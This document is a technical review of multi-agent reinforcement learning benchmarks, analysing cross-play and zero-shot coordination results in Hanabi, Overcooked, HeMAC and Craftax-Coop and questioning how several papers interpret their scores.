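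*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies cross-play with a small guessing game that helps to explain why separate training runs disagree. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or show Bob the pet and lose 3 points. Either player can also give up, which earns 1 point.

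The best self-play teams use the light and earn 10 points. Because nothing in the game favours either code, half of them will learn that "on" means cat, and the other half that it means dog. Two agents with the same code earn 10, and two with opposite codes lose 10, so average cross-play across many runs is 0. If Alice always shows Bob the pet, the team earns only 7, but does so with any sensible partner.

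The light is an arbitrary signal whose meaning depends on an agreement. Showing the pet is grounded communication because it gives Bob reliable information whatever Alice intends. Hanabi's hints are partly grounded and partly conventional. The simulator guarantees that a card described as red is red, but whether the hint also means "play it" depends on convention.

Other-play, a training method from 2020, discourages arbitrary codes by randomly relabelling the game for each agent. In the guessing game, it would swap cat and dog for Alice in half the episodes without telling Bob. A team that relied on the light would guess wrong half the time and average 0, while a team that showed the pet would still earn 7. The programmer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways.

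Removing arbitrary codes is not always enough to make agents coordinate with strangers. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer et al., 2026) describes a game in which two agents have several steps to point at cards, then must privately choose the same one of five. Agents given ordinary training matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance level with strangers. Agents trained with other-play matched at chance level even with their own partners. They no longer had a habit such as "always choose green", but they had not learned to use pointing to agree on a card.

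### Hanabi scores since 2025

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, trained two-player Hanabi teams with IPPO. The teams averaged 24.04 in self-play but only 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 colour arrangements raised the cross-play score to 8.61. Most of the gap remained, so colours can't be the only source of incompatible conventions.

Their own method looks for a wider set of relabellings. It takes several well-trained teams and learns ways of swapping actions and observations that leave these teams' scores almost unchanged. It then uses these swaps in other-play, so an agent must learn to play with partners whose conventions differ in more than colour names. The cross-play score rose to 21.64, while the self-play score fell only slightly, to 23.74. The method doesn't require the programmer to list the interchangeable labels.

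Forkel and colleagues obtained still higher scores by changing one setting of ordinary IPPO. PPO normally includes an entropy bonus, which pushes the policy to choose actions more randomly. They made this bonus several times larger than usual in Hanabi and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores, in that order. For comparison, they include off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. This keeps private conventions from forming.

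| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, small entropy bonus | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| IPPO, large entropy bonus | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| Same, with separate processing of public and private information | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | – | – |

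In two-player Hanabi, separately trained agents now score almost as well with each other as with their training partners. WTFWThat's five-player score of 24.89 remains higher than every learned score in the table, which suggests that an elaborate prearranged code still helps with five players.

The guessing game shows why a large bonus might help. With a small bonus, a chance preference for "on means cat" reinforces itself, because Bob starts to guess cat when the light is on, which gives Alice a reason to turn it on for cat. A large enough bonus for randomness cancels the preference before this happens. Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same policy from any starting point. The proof covers an idealised case in which the policy stores separate probabilities for every possible history and training follows the exact gradient.

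This shared policy need not be good. If the penalty for showing the pet is 8 points instead of 3, showing it still earns 2 points when Bob guesses correctly, more than the 1 point for giving up. But during training, Bob's choices are so random that Alice can't rely on him to guess correctly, so she learns to give up. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap closed only once the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn.

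The Hanabi baselines are also unstable. For two-player IPPO with the small bonus, the same paper reports cross-play of 15.45 in one table and 22.78 in another, with the same stated settings. Each average comes from only four training runs, because one run takes more than 40 hours. The result with the large bonus was similar both times (24.45 and 24.48), but it depended on the setting that controls how far training relies on the critic's estimates. Lowering this setting from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced cross-play from 24.48 to 16.18, while self-play stayed at about 24.5.

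Real partners differ by more than a random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust such methods are to differences in implementation. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides stand-ins for human partners, trained partly on more than 100,000 human games, and its baselines include an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) has language models play a smaller version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, so the maximum score is 9 and the results aren't comparable with those above.

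### Overcooked: unfamiliar situations in a visible kitchen

Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game, puts two cooks in a small grid-world kitchen. They collect ingredients, cook them in a pot, put the soup on a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information to share, but they can still choose incompatible plans. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they can both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but they get in each other's way if they walk in opposite directions.

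Many researchers have used Overcooked to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, asked whether the cross-play gap in Overcooked comes from incompatible plans. An agent may also fail because a new partner creates situations the agent never saw in training. For example, they found that some trained agents stopped making progress when a human partner put plates on several counters.

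They illustrate the difference with a variant of the pet game. Alice must press one of several numbered buttons, which lights the lamp whose number is twice the button's number, plus 1 if the pet is a dog. Pressing button 3 lights lamp 6 for a cat and lamp 7 for a dog. Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the lamp's number is even, whichever button Alice prefers. But agents trained in self-play failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned what to do only for the few lamps his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

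To test whether this also explains the gap in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per layout in the ordinary way and ten with augmented starting states. The augmented training repeats these steps ten times:

1. Pair the ten agents in all combinations and record the games.
2. Save every tenth state from the recordings.
3. Train each agent with its own copy, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state.

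Agents therefore encounter situations that other agents have created, but they never train with those agents. Total training is the same as before. The table gives the average scores.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
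| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Cross-play scores roughly doubled on Coordination Ring and more than doubled on Counter Circuit, and no pair failed completely any more. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations caused much of the gap between self-play and cross-play. But a gap of 71 points remains on Coordination Ring and 44 on Counter Circuit, which is about a quarter of the self-play score in both cases, or two to four soups per episode. Gessler and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the gap as nearly closed on all layouts.

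The remaining gap on Coordination Ring may come partly from differences in skill. Half of the augmented agents scored about the same in self-play as the ordinary ones, while some found a faster method that scored around 300 points. The reported average and spread would fit two equally sized groups scoring 225 and 313. If mixed pairs worked at the slower agent's pace, this alone would produce a gap of about 24 points. Incompatible plans are an obvious candidate to explain the other 47.

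The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis than as a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. The saved states come from the same ten agents that later serve as test partners, so each agent has practised in situations that its future partners tend to create. Forkel and colleagues also found that cross-play on the original layouts could keep improving up to an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.50. Gessler and colleagues used 0.04, so their ordinary agents may have been less compatible than IPPO agents can be.

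### What OvercookedV2 hides

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that agents have to share information. Agents see only objects within a set radius, two squares in the main experiments. This restriction alone changes little. On the original layouts with limited sight, agents with a new recurrent network scored about as well as, or better than, earlier agents that could see everything.

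The main change is that the kitchen now has several ingredients and a recipe that the simulator draws at random at the start of each episode. It can also draw a new recipe after every correct delivery. A block called the recipe indicator displays the current recipe, but only nearby agents can see it. In the layouts that test coordination, walls and counters keep one cook away from the indicator. The two cooks have the same sensors and actions, so only the floor plan gives them different information and jobs.

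The main experiments use two recipes, and delivering the wrong soup loses 20 points. A cook who ignored its partner and guessed the recipe would average 10 points per delivery without this penalty, but averages 0 with it. A positive average score therefore requires information about the recipe. In Speaker-Listener, by contrast, the listener can avoid half of the penalty for guessing by waiting in the middle.

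There are three classes of layout, each in a simple and a larger version. They differ in how the informed cook can pass on the recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows its partner the recipe for a short time but costs points. It can also use free arbitrary signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on a counter. This extends the pet game over many steps.
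- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to establish a code during the episode.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can carry the right ingredient or put it in the pot, and its partner has to understand what this implies about the recipe.

The feedback in Test-Time Protocol Formation could be very effective in helping unfamiliar partners coordinate. Suppose the informed cook always puts an onion on the counter for one recipe and broccoli for the other, but its partner doesn't know which is which. The partner can guess, then keep its interpretation if the first soup is right and switch if it is wrong. The first delivery is then worth 0 on average and every later one 20, so the pair scores only about 20 points less than a team that agreed on the code in advance.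 Real strangers would also have to recognise which actions are signals, but good cross-play is possible in principle.

### Scores with unfamiliar cooks

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods, with ten training runs each: ordinary self-play, augmented starting states, other-play and fictitious co-play. For other-play, they swapped the two recipe ingredients at random in each agent's observations. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to work with eight self-play agents at three stages of their training. Each cell below gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

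| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Augmented states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
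| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Agents trained in ordinary self-play did well with their own partners but often scored below 0 with unfamiliar ones, worse than a team that delivered nothing. In recorded episodes, they used conventions such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, some stopped moving and others kept delivering the wrong soup.

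On the simple Test-Time Protocol layout, other-play raised the cross-play score from −81 to −3. The agents may have understood each other better, but making fewer deliveries of any kind would also have moved their score closer to zero. Only scores well above zero, such as the 46 points for fictitious co-play on the simple Grounded Coordination layout, show that unfamiliar partners usually delivered the right soup.

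Gessler and colleagues conclude that familiarity with more situations isn't enough in OvercookedV2, and the results support this for four of the five layouts in the table. But on Demo Cook, augmented starting states raised cross-play from 36 to 112 and cut the gap from 138 to 54 points, so much of the difficulty there apparently came from unfamiliar situations. That is plausible because an onion in the pot indicates the recipe without any prior agreement, provided the partner has learned to respond to it wherever and whenever it appears.

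### A smaller gap without a better team

Muglich and colleagues also applied their learned relabellings to the simple Grounded Coordination layout. Average cross-play rose from 6.74 with ordinary IPPO to 15.8, and the gap shrank from about 156 points to 12. They describe the result as more consistent coordination.

But most of that reduction came from a drop in self-play, from 162.33 to 27.81. The ordinary teams earned the equivalent of about eight correct soups with their own partners. The new teams earned less than two with their own partners and less than one with strangers. A team that never delivered anything would have no gap at all, because it would score 0 in both tests. The gap measures how much agents lose by changing partners, so it has to be read together with the cross-play score. The same method was a real improvement in Hanabi, where it raised cross-play to 21.64 and kept self-play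 high.

The baseline is uncertain here too. Gessler and colleagues measured −55 for ordinary self-play on this layout, 62 points below Muglich and colleagues' figure. Muglich and colleagues had only five agents, and their pairs were either highly compatible or incompatible. In an idealised case with two opposite codes, matching pairs would score 162 and mismatched pairs −162. If three of the five agents used one code and two the other, 4 of the 10 pairs would match, and the average cross-play score would be about −32. If the split were four to one, 6 pairs would match, and the average would be about +32. One agent's choice of code would thus change the result by 65 points, much more than the new method's 9-point improvement.

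### The frame around the view

Scores with unfamiliar partners can also depend on how the visible information is formatted. Benintendi and colleagues trained agents with other-play on the simple Demo Cook layout and got a cross-play score of 116.8. Gessler and colleagues had reported 47 for the same method and layout. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the format of the observations.

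In the original format, the observation is a grid the size of the whole kitchen. The simulator fills in the squares the agent can see and sets the rest to zero, so a pot in the top corner always appears in the same place in the network's input. Benintendi and colleagues instead cut out the visible area and centre it on the agent, so the pot's place in the input depends on where it is relative to the agent. They found that agents using the original format developed additional conventions tied to fixed positions in the kitchen. Other-play did not prevent these conventions, because it swapped only the ingredients.

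With the centred view, even ordinary IPPO scored 104.2 in cross-play, compared with the 36 that Gessler and colleagues reported. The view may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways, including the use of images as input. Still, the gap is much larger than the differences between training methods in the new study. That study's own method, MATE, had the best cross-play score at 132.2 (±3.0), compared with 125.3 (±14.4) for IPPO with a large entropy bonus and 116.8 (±10.9) for other-play.

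Unlike the other methods, MATE also gives each agent a map of where its partner's network is directing its attention, and training rewards the agent for attending to the same objects. To keep the map from revealing the recipe, Benintendi and colleagues show an agent only the part that lies within its own view. The two views overlapped in about 262 of 400 steps, which limited how much the map could help. MATE made a clearer difference in a version of Level-Based Foraging with full sight, where two agents have to load every apple together. Its cross-play score was 0.446, compared with 0.229 for IPPO. The agents see the same apples, but several are equally good targets, so unfamiliar partners still have to agree on which one to collect first.

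## HeMAC: drones and ground vehicles with different sensors and controls

Agents in the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC) have different sensors, controls and jobs, whereas the players in Hanabi and the cooks in OvercookedV2 differ only in what they know. In HeMAC, a team of drones and ground vehicles searches for moving targets on a randomly generated two-dimensional map. Dansereau and colleagues built HeMAC because they found existing benchmarks either too easy or not heterogeneous enough. They concluded from their first experiments that current methods do worse as heterogeneity increases. This may be true, but the more heterogeneous tasks are also harder in several other ways, so the experiments don't establish it.

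### Three kinds of vehicle

| | Quadcopter | Observer | Provisioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | agile drone at low altitude | fast fixed-wing drone at high altitude | ground vehicle |
| Sensor | short range, all 360 degrees | longer range, forward cone | local view |
| Movement | any horizontal direction, around buildings | like an aeroplane, above the buildings | along roads only |
| Controls | direction of movement | steering | travel between intersections |
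| Limits | battery; carries one target at a time | cannot reach targets; must be near a building to communicate | cannot leave the roads |
| Role | reach targets | find targets and guide Quadcopters | recharge Quadcopters and collect targets |

Some of these limits apply only in the harder tasks. In every task, the two drones divide the work the same way, with the Observer spotting distant targets it can't descend to and the Quadcopter reaching targets it can't see from far away.

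This is meaningful partial observability, since the Observer may know where a target is when the Quadcopter doesn't. But unlike the speaker in MPE's Speaker-Listener, the Observer doesn't have to learn how to communicate what it knows. According to *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025), once an Observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too, even if it is outside their own field of view. The Observer therefore has to learn where to fly so that it spots targets for the others.

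### What each challenge adds

HeMAC has 11 listed scenarios across three challenges. Each scenario is named for the number and type of agents in its team, so 3q1o1p has three Quadcopters, one Observer and one Provisioner. Teams range from 2 to 28 agents.

In Simple Fleet, the team tries to reach a single moving target as often as possible in a fixed number of steps. Each time it does, a new target appears somewhere else. Fleet adds more targets, batteries that the Quadcopters must recharge at a base, and buildings they must avoid. The Observers fly above the buildings but have to stay close to one to send information. In Complex Fleet, a Quadcopter that reaches a target must then take it to a gathering point, one target per trip, or hand it to a Provisioner, which can also recharge the Quadcopter on the way.

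The next table compares the scenarios for which Dansereau and colleagues plotted results.

| | Simple Fleet, 1q1o | Fleet, 3q1o | Complex Fleet, 3q1o2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of agent | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Number of agents | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Targets at a time | 1 | several | several |
| Obstacles | none | buildings | buildings |
| Quadcopter batteries | unlimited | limited | limited |
| Observers' communication | anywhere on the map | only near buildings | only near buildings |
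| After reaching a target | nothing more to do | nothing more to do | bring it back |

Dansereau and colleagues describe the plotted scenarios as the easiest in each challenge, but the plotted Complex Fleet scenario is labelled 3q1o2p, and the easiest one on their list is 3q1o1p. The label 3q1o2p doesn't appear on their list or on the shorter one in MOSAIC's *HeMAC*, the documentation of a platform that includes the benchmark. It may be a typing error, or the experiment may have used an extra Provisioner. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to run both versions.

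### Taking turns

HeMAC uses PettingZoo's turn-based interface, the Agent-Environment Cycle. The program goes through the agents in order and repeats three steps for each:

1. It asks the simulator for the current agent's latest observation and reward.
2. It passes the observation to that agent's policy, which picks an action from that agent's own list.
3. It sends the action to the simulator and moves on to the next agent.

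The program handles one agent at a time, which suits a mixed team because a Provisioner's observation need not be the same length as a Quadcopter's. Agents in a Dec-POMDP act simultaneously, but a turn-based simulator can reproduce this by waiting until every agent has chosen an action before moving any of them.

Observations and actions differ in length between agent types, and by default HeMAC mixes continuous numbers with discrete choices. Dansereau and colleagues chose this design to encourage methods that handle such agents directly. For methods that can't, they also provide discrete and continuous versions of all the controls, and users can pad the spaces to equal sizes.

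### Is padding harmful?

Dansereau and colleagues object that padding can slow learning and lead to inefficient policies, and that converting between continuous and discrete controls can remove useful actions.

Two papers from 2020 are more favourable to padding. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a version of the Terry et al. paper discussed in the first section, argues that a shared network can still represent the best policy with padding. *Specializing Inter-Agent Communication in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information* reports faster training, but this probably came from the parameter sharing that padding made possible, so it doesn't contradict the claim that longer lists are themselves a burden.

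Extra inputs that are always zero are nearly harmless for a type of agent that has its own network, because the weights that multiply those inputs have no effect and don't change in training. Unused outputs can do more damage. Suppose a truck has three real actions and two dummy actions that do nothing. The exploration setting in the HeMAC experiment initially had agents choose actions at random 80% of the time. If the dummy actions stay available, the truck wastes 0.8 × 2/5, or 32%, of its steps on them.

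Dummy outputs can also distort what a method like QMIX learns. QMIX estimates the value of an action partly from the highest action value at the next step. If the truck's real actions are worth at most 6 but the network assigns 9 to a dummy, the estimate includes 8.1 instead of 5.4 with a discount factor of 0.9. The 2020 paper on agent classes avoids both problems by ignoring unavailable actions when agents choose and when the program calculates the training error. A fair test of padding would have to do the same.

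Dansereau and colleagues didn't compare padded and unpadded versions of the same method, so HeMAC provides no direct evidence for their objection. Running IPPO with and without padding would be a simple test, since it works either way.

### Trained teams against simple rules

The experiment compared IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX, with 10 training runs of 1 million steps each. Dansereau and colleagues used *BenchMARL* (2023), a library that runs different methods with common settings where possible. They padded observations and actions for QMIX. The policies were feed-forward networks with two layers of 256 units.

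Every agent on the team receives 10 points when one of them reaches a target and, in Complex Fleet, another 25 when one retrieves it. A Quadcopter that hits an obstacle loses 20 points, and so does an Observer that flies too far off the map. These penalties apply only to the agent responsible, so HeMAC isn't strictly a Dec-POMDP, although Dansereau and colleagues define it as one. Raw scores from different challenges aren't comparable, because a target can earn 35 points in Complex Fleet but only 10 in the others.

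A team that follows hand-written rules serves as a baseline. The Quadcopters steer around obstacles as they fly towards positions the Observers report. The Observers circle the map, staying near buildings. The Provisioners drive at random between intersections and recharge Quadcopters that are low on energy.

In Simple Fleet, IPPO and MAPPO clearly beat the rule-based baseline, while QMIX did poorly. In Fleet, neither IPPO nor MAPPO was significantly better than the baseline. In Complex Fleet, IPPO was again not significantly better, and MAPPO scored below both IPPO and the baseline. QMIX was the worst method overall.

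Dansereau and colleagues conclude that greater complexity and heterogeneity make it hard for current methods to beat even simple rules. They think heterogeneity in particular is the likely reason that QMIX failed and MAPPO performed worse than IPPO.

### What else could explain the decline

IPPO and MAPPO had already lost their lead in Fleet, which has the same two types of agent as Simple Fleet. The types are arguably more different in Fleet, because only Quadcopters have batteries and only Observers need a building nearby to communicate. This greater heterogeneity could explain the change, but batteries and buildings would also make the task harder for a team consisting entirely of Quadcopters. Dansereau and colleagues did not measure how much heterogeneity increases from one challenge to the next. The distance proposed by Hu and colleagues would be one way to do so.

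Fleet also changes the comparison between trained and rule-based agents, because obstacles are one of the difficulties it adds. The rule-based Quadcopters can avoid buildings from the start, while the trained ones have to learn this by crashing. Simple Fleet has no obstacles, so the avoidance rule gives no advantage there.

The trained teams' lack of memory is a less convincing explanation for their failure to beat the rule-based team, which seems to need hardly any memory itself. Flying towards a reported position, circling the map and turning at random can all depend on the current situation alone. If the observations contain what the rules use, a feed-forward network could represent much the same behaviour. In that case, training failed to find that behaviour or anything better. Memory should still help in general, for example by letting a Quadcopter head for where it last saw a target.

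One possible reason is the discount factor of 0.9, which makes the agents give little weight to distant rewards. If bringing a target back takes 30 steps, the 25-point reward is worth only 25 × 0.9^30, or about 1.1 points, when the trip begins. With a factor of 0.99, it would be worth 18.5. The same discounting affects an Observer that moves into position long before a Quadcopter catches anything, and a Quadcopter deciding whether to recharge. Such long delays are more common in the harder challenges, so the low discount factor probably hurts performance more there.

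Training was also short, at 1 million steps, compared with the 40 million Papadopoulos and colleagues used for their warehouse robots. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced another team game with specialised agents, in which a recurrent version of IPPO lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million steps but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. Step counts aren't equivalent across simulators, but the reversal shows that early comparisons with scripted agents can be very misleading. Since a HeMAC run took only one to two hours on a laptop, training ten times longer should be practical.

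MAPPO's poor result in Complex Fleet may come from the size of the team. Its critic has to evaluate situations with six agents instead of two, and Pshenitsyn and colleagues blamed a similar problem for MAPPO's failure with mixed teams in CAMAR. QMIX's failure is even weaker evidence about the effect of heterogeneity, because QMIX also delivered almost nothing in the warehouse tasks, where the robots are identical.

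The claim that QMIX assumes homogeneous agents is also only partly right. Its mixing network receives one number from each agent, the value of the chosen action, however many actions that agent has. The usual implementation requires every agent to have inputs and outputs of the same size only because all agents share one network.

### Runs that would separate the causes

HeMAC is adjustable enough to test most of these explanations:

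- To test the added difficulties, train the same team in different worlds. The line-up 3q1o appears in both Simple Fleet and Fleet, so it is possible to start from the first and add batteries, buildings, extra targets and communication limits one at a time.
- To test team size, train six Quadcopters in Fleet. HeMAC supports teams with only one type of agent. If MAPPO falls below IPPO there too, heterogeneity can't be the whole explanation.
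- To test unequal inputs and outputs, take a team of identical Quadcopters and shuffle the order of each one's observations and actions. The task stays exactly the same, so any loss comes from how the networks handle the different formats.
- To test the training settings, repeat all three challenges with 10 million steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and recurrent networks, changing one setting at a time.
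- To test padding, run IPPO with and without it, and run QMIX on a team of identical agents that doesn't need it.

Heterogeneity itself is harder to vary. Replacing the Observer with another Quadcopter makes the team more uniform, but it also removes the long-range view. Giving every drone both abilities makes the team uniform but also makes the task easier. Raw scores from such teams therefore don't isolate how much heterogeneity hurts performance, although a change in the ranking of the methods would still be informative.

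Dansereau and colleagues left HAPPO and related methods, which are designed for teams of heterogeneous agents, for future work. LeRoy and Kolb's later experiments included neither these methods nor recurrent policies, so we don't yet know whether the methods best suited to HeMAC perform better than those already tested.

### Sharing a network within a type

Dansereau and colleagues also trained IPPO with and without parameter sharing among agents of the same type, and sharing did not improve performance. They explain that a shared policy has to learn different strategies and ways of processing observations. That explanation would fit sharing between drones and ground vehicles, but these agents shared only with others that had the same sensors and controls. In a team like 3q1o, only the three Quadcopters can share parameters. In 1q1o, no two agents are of the same type, so the two versions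 are identical.

LeRoy and Kolb found a much larger difference. They trained teams of two drones and two Observers, with batteries, for 3 million steps. They tested IPPO with a separate network for each agent, PPO with one network per type, and their own method, Rotating Policy Training. Their method keeps three policies for each agent, trained with PPO, DQN and A2C respectively, and picks one at random for each agent in every episode. It needed 9 million steps in total so that each policy got 3 million.

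| Method | Usual teammates | One unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one network per type | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |
| IPPO, one network per agent | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating Policy Training | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that the shared version struggled with the different types of agent, but each type again had its own network. Two identical drones could do reasonably well by each flying towards the nearest visible target, and one network can easily represent that policy. A score near zero therefore looks more like a problem with the settings or the code than a limit of parameter sharing.

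### An unfamiliar teammate

For the last column, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one randomly chosen agent per episode with a policy they trained separately using DDQN, another method that learns the value of each action. IPPO's average didn't fall, so they conclude that its agents had learned the game itself rather than the habits of their training partners.

This contrasts sharply with Hanabi, where the same method's scores could collapse with a new partner, but the HeMAC test is less demanding. Only one of the four agents was unfamiliar, and the team has little need for a private code because the simulator shares target positions automatically. The replaced agent may also have contributed little, which could be checked by replacing it with one that moves at random. If the score still didn't fall, the test would provide no evidence about cooperation with strangers.

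LeRoy and Kolb treat the difference between IPPO and their own method as statistically insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. But standard deviations alone can't show whether the difference is significant, because the uncertainty of an average also depends on the number of episodes. If the figures describe variation between episodes, about 225 episodes per method would make the 28-point gap with usual teammates twice its standard error. Showing that one training method is reliably better would also require training each one several times, since a single run can turn out well by luck.

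## Craftax-Coop and MARL-BattleGrounds: teams of specialists

Roles in Craftax-Coop (November 2025) are stricter than in HeMAC, where a Quadcopter can reach some targets without help from an Observer. Only one of Craftax-Coop's three agents can gather food and water, only one can make pickaxes, and only one can make the better swords. MARL-BattleGrounds (October 2026) sets two teams of five specialists against each other. In both games the simulator also gives agents a lot of information about their teammates, so differences in ability matter more than differences in information.

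### Why Craftax needed roles

Craftax-Coop is based on *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), a single-player survival game. The player gathers materials, crafts tools, fights monsters and descends through nine randomly generated floors. There are 65 achievements, such as making a particular tool, and each earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time the player completes it in an episode. One of the game's designers completed all of them in about five hours of play.

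Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) released two team versions of Craftax in *Multi-Agent Craftax*. Craftax-MA adds players but keeps the original rules almost unchanged, so nothing in it requires a second player. MAPPO teams earned less than 15% of the maximum reward, and the average reward per agent fell as teams grew, especially when agents shared all their rewards. Al Omari and colleagues attribute this to noisier credit assignment and to competition for food, water and stone.

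Craftax-Coop makes it impossible for one agent to do everything:

| Role | Abilities no teammate has | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | craft pickaxes, craft and place torches, place stone | supplies stone and ores |
| Forager | hunt animals for food, drink from lakes and fountains, grow crops | can carry more food and water |
| Warrior | craft stone swords and all better swords | does double damage, can use a bow |

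All three agents can move, fight, enchant equipment and improve their own attributes. Each agent's observation includes its role, which works like the agent index in the first section and lets one shared network control all three agents.

The agents share every reward, whoever earns it. The team can earn at most 581 points, compared with 678 (3 × 226) for three players in Craftax-MA, presumably because some achievements are open to only one role.

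### From the Miner's stone to the Warrior's sword

Making a stone sword takes two agents:

1. The Miner crafts a pickaxe and uses it to mine stone. The Warrior can't make a pickaxe, and the Miner can't give it one, because agents can trade only raw materials, food and water.
2. The Warrior requests stone. Both teammates receive the request, which stays open for 10 steps.
3. The Miner gives the Warrior stone before the request expires. They can be any distance apart.
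4. The Warrior crafts the sword, which the Miner can't do even though it has the stone.

Meanwhile, the Forager has to keep both of them supplied with food and water. Later, the Warrior can make a diamond sword the same way once the Miner has found a diamond.

No team can earn the sword achievement without a trade, so the task guarantees interdependence much more strongly than SMAC's mixed teams do. The required behaviour can still be very simple. A Warrior that keeps asking for stone and a Miner that hands it over whenever asked would be enough.

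The 10-step window also makes the first trade easier to discover. Agents choose from more than 50 actions, so a Miner acting at random has less than a 2% chance of picking the right "give" action at any step, but up to about 17% over ten steps. The Miner also has to be carrying stone at the time, which is much less likely early in training.

### What the simulator gives back

Each agent sees its own inventory and its immediate surroundings, an area of 9 by 11 squares in the single-player game. Craftax-Coop adds each teammate's health, role and current resource request, as well as the direction to any teammate that is off screen.

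These additions remove much of the need to share hidden information. The Miner can't see the Warrior's inventory, but it can learn what the Warrior wants from a request. Unlike the speaker and listener in MPE, the agents don't have to invent a code, because the simulator fixes the meaning of every request. They can trade at any distance, so they don't have to find each other to do it. An agent has to walk to a dead teammate to revive it, but it knows which way to go.

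Some relevant information remains private. Suppose the Miner is digging beside a lake while the Forager searches for water on the other side of the map. The Miner can ask for water but can't say where the lake is. The Forager sees only that the Miner is thirsty and somewhere to the east. This partial observability is meaningful, but the agents, like the warehouse robots, have almost no means of resolving it. Teammates' food and water levels are also hidden, so a Forager that receives no request may learn of a shortage only when a teammate's health starts to fall.

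Training the same team with and without these extra facts would measure how much the facts help. The game's roles force agents to exchange goods, which doesn't by itself require them to share what they know.

### More trading, lower return

Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO, IPPO, and a combination of PQN and VDN. PQN learns action values from many games running in parallel. All three used recurrent networks and trained for 1 billion steps, with three runs each.

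The final returns were similar. MAPPO learned fastest at first but ended with the lowest return. Yet its agents traded most, followed by IPPO's and then PQN's. MAPPO's Warriors were also the most likely to make a stone sword, followed by IPPO's, while PQN's never made one.

This can happen because of how points are awarded. Trading earns none by itself. If the stone sword counts as a basic achievement, as seems likely for such an early tool, it is worth 1 of the 581 points, or about 0.2%. In the original game, each point of health lost reduces the reward by 0.1, so losing ten more points of health would cancel out the sword. A team that has learned the whole chain from stone to sword can therefore score lower than one that hasn't if its agents fight or explore slightly worse.

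The number of trades can also mislead, since two agents could pass the same piece of wood back and forth. The sword rate is better evidence of cooperation because it rises only when the whole chain works. Al Omari and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap in the algorithms' ability to cooperate. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only three runs and MAPPO used fewer parallel games due to memory limits. The return would still be a poor measure of trading if the ranking changed.

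### Dying of thirst

Most of the trained agents died of thirst or hunger. Al Omari and colleagues suspected a credit assignment problem, because an agent that fails to drink loses health only many steps later. To test this, they added 0.1 to the reward for every unit of food or water an agent gained and subtracted 0.1 for every unit it lost, and MAPPO's return rose noticeably.

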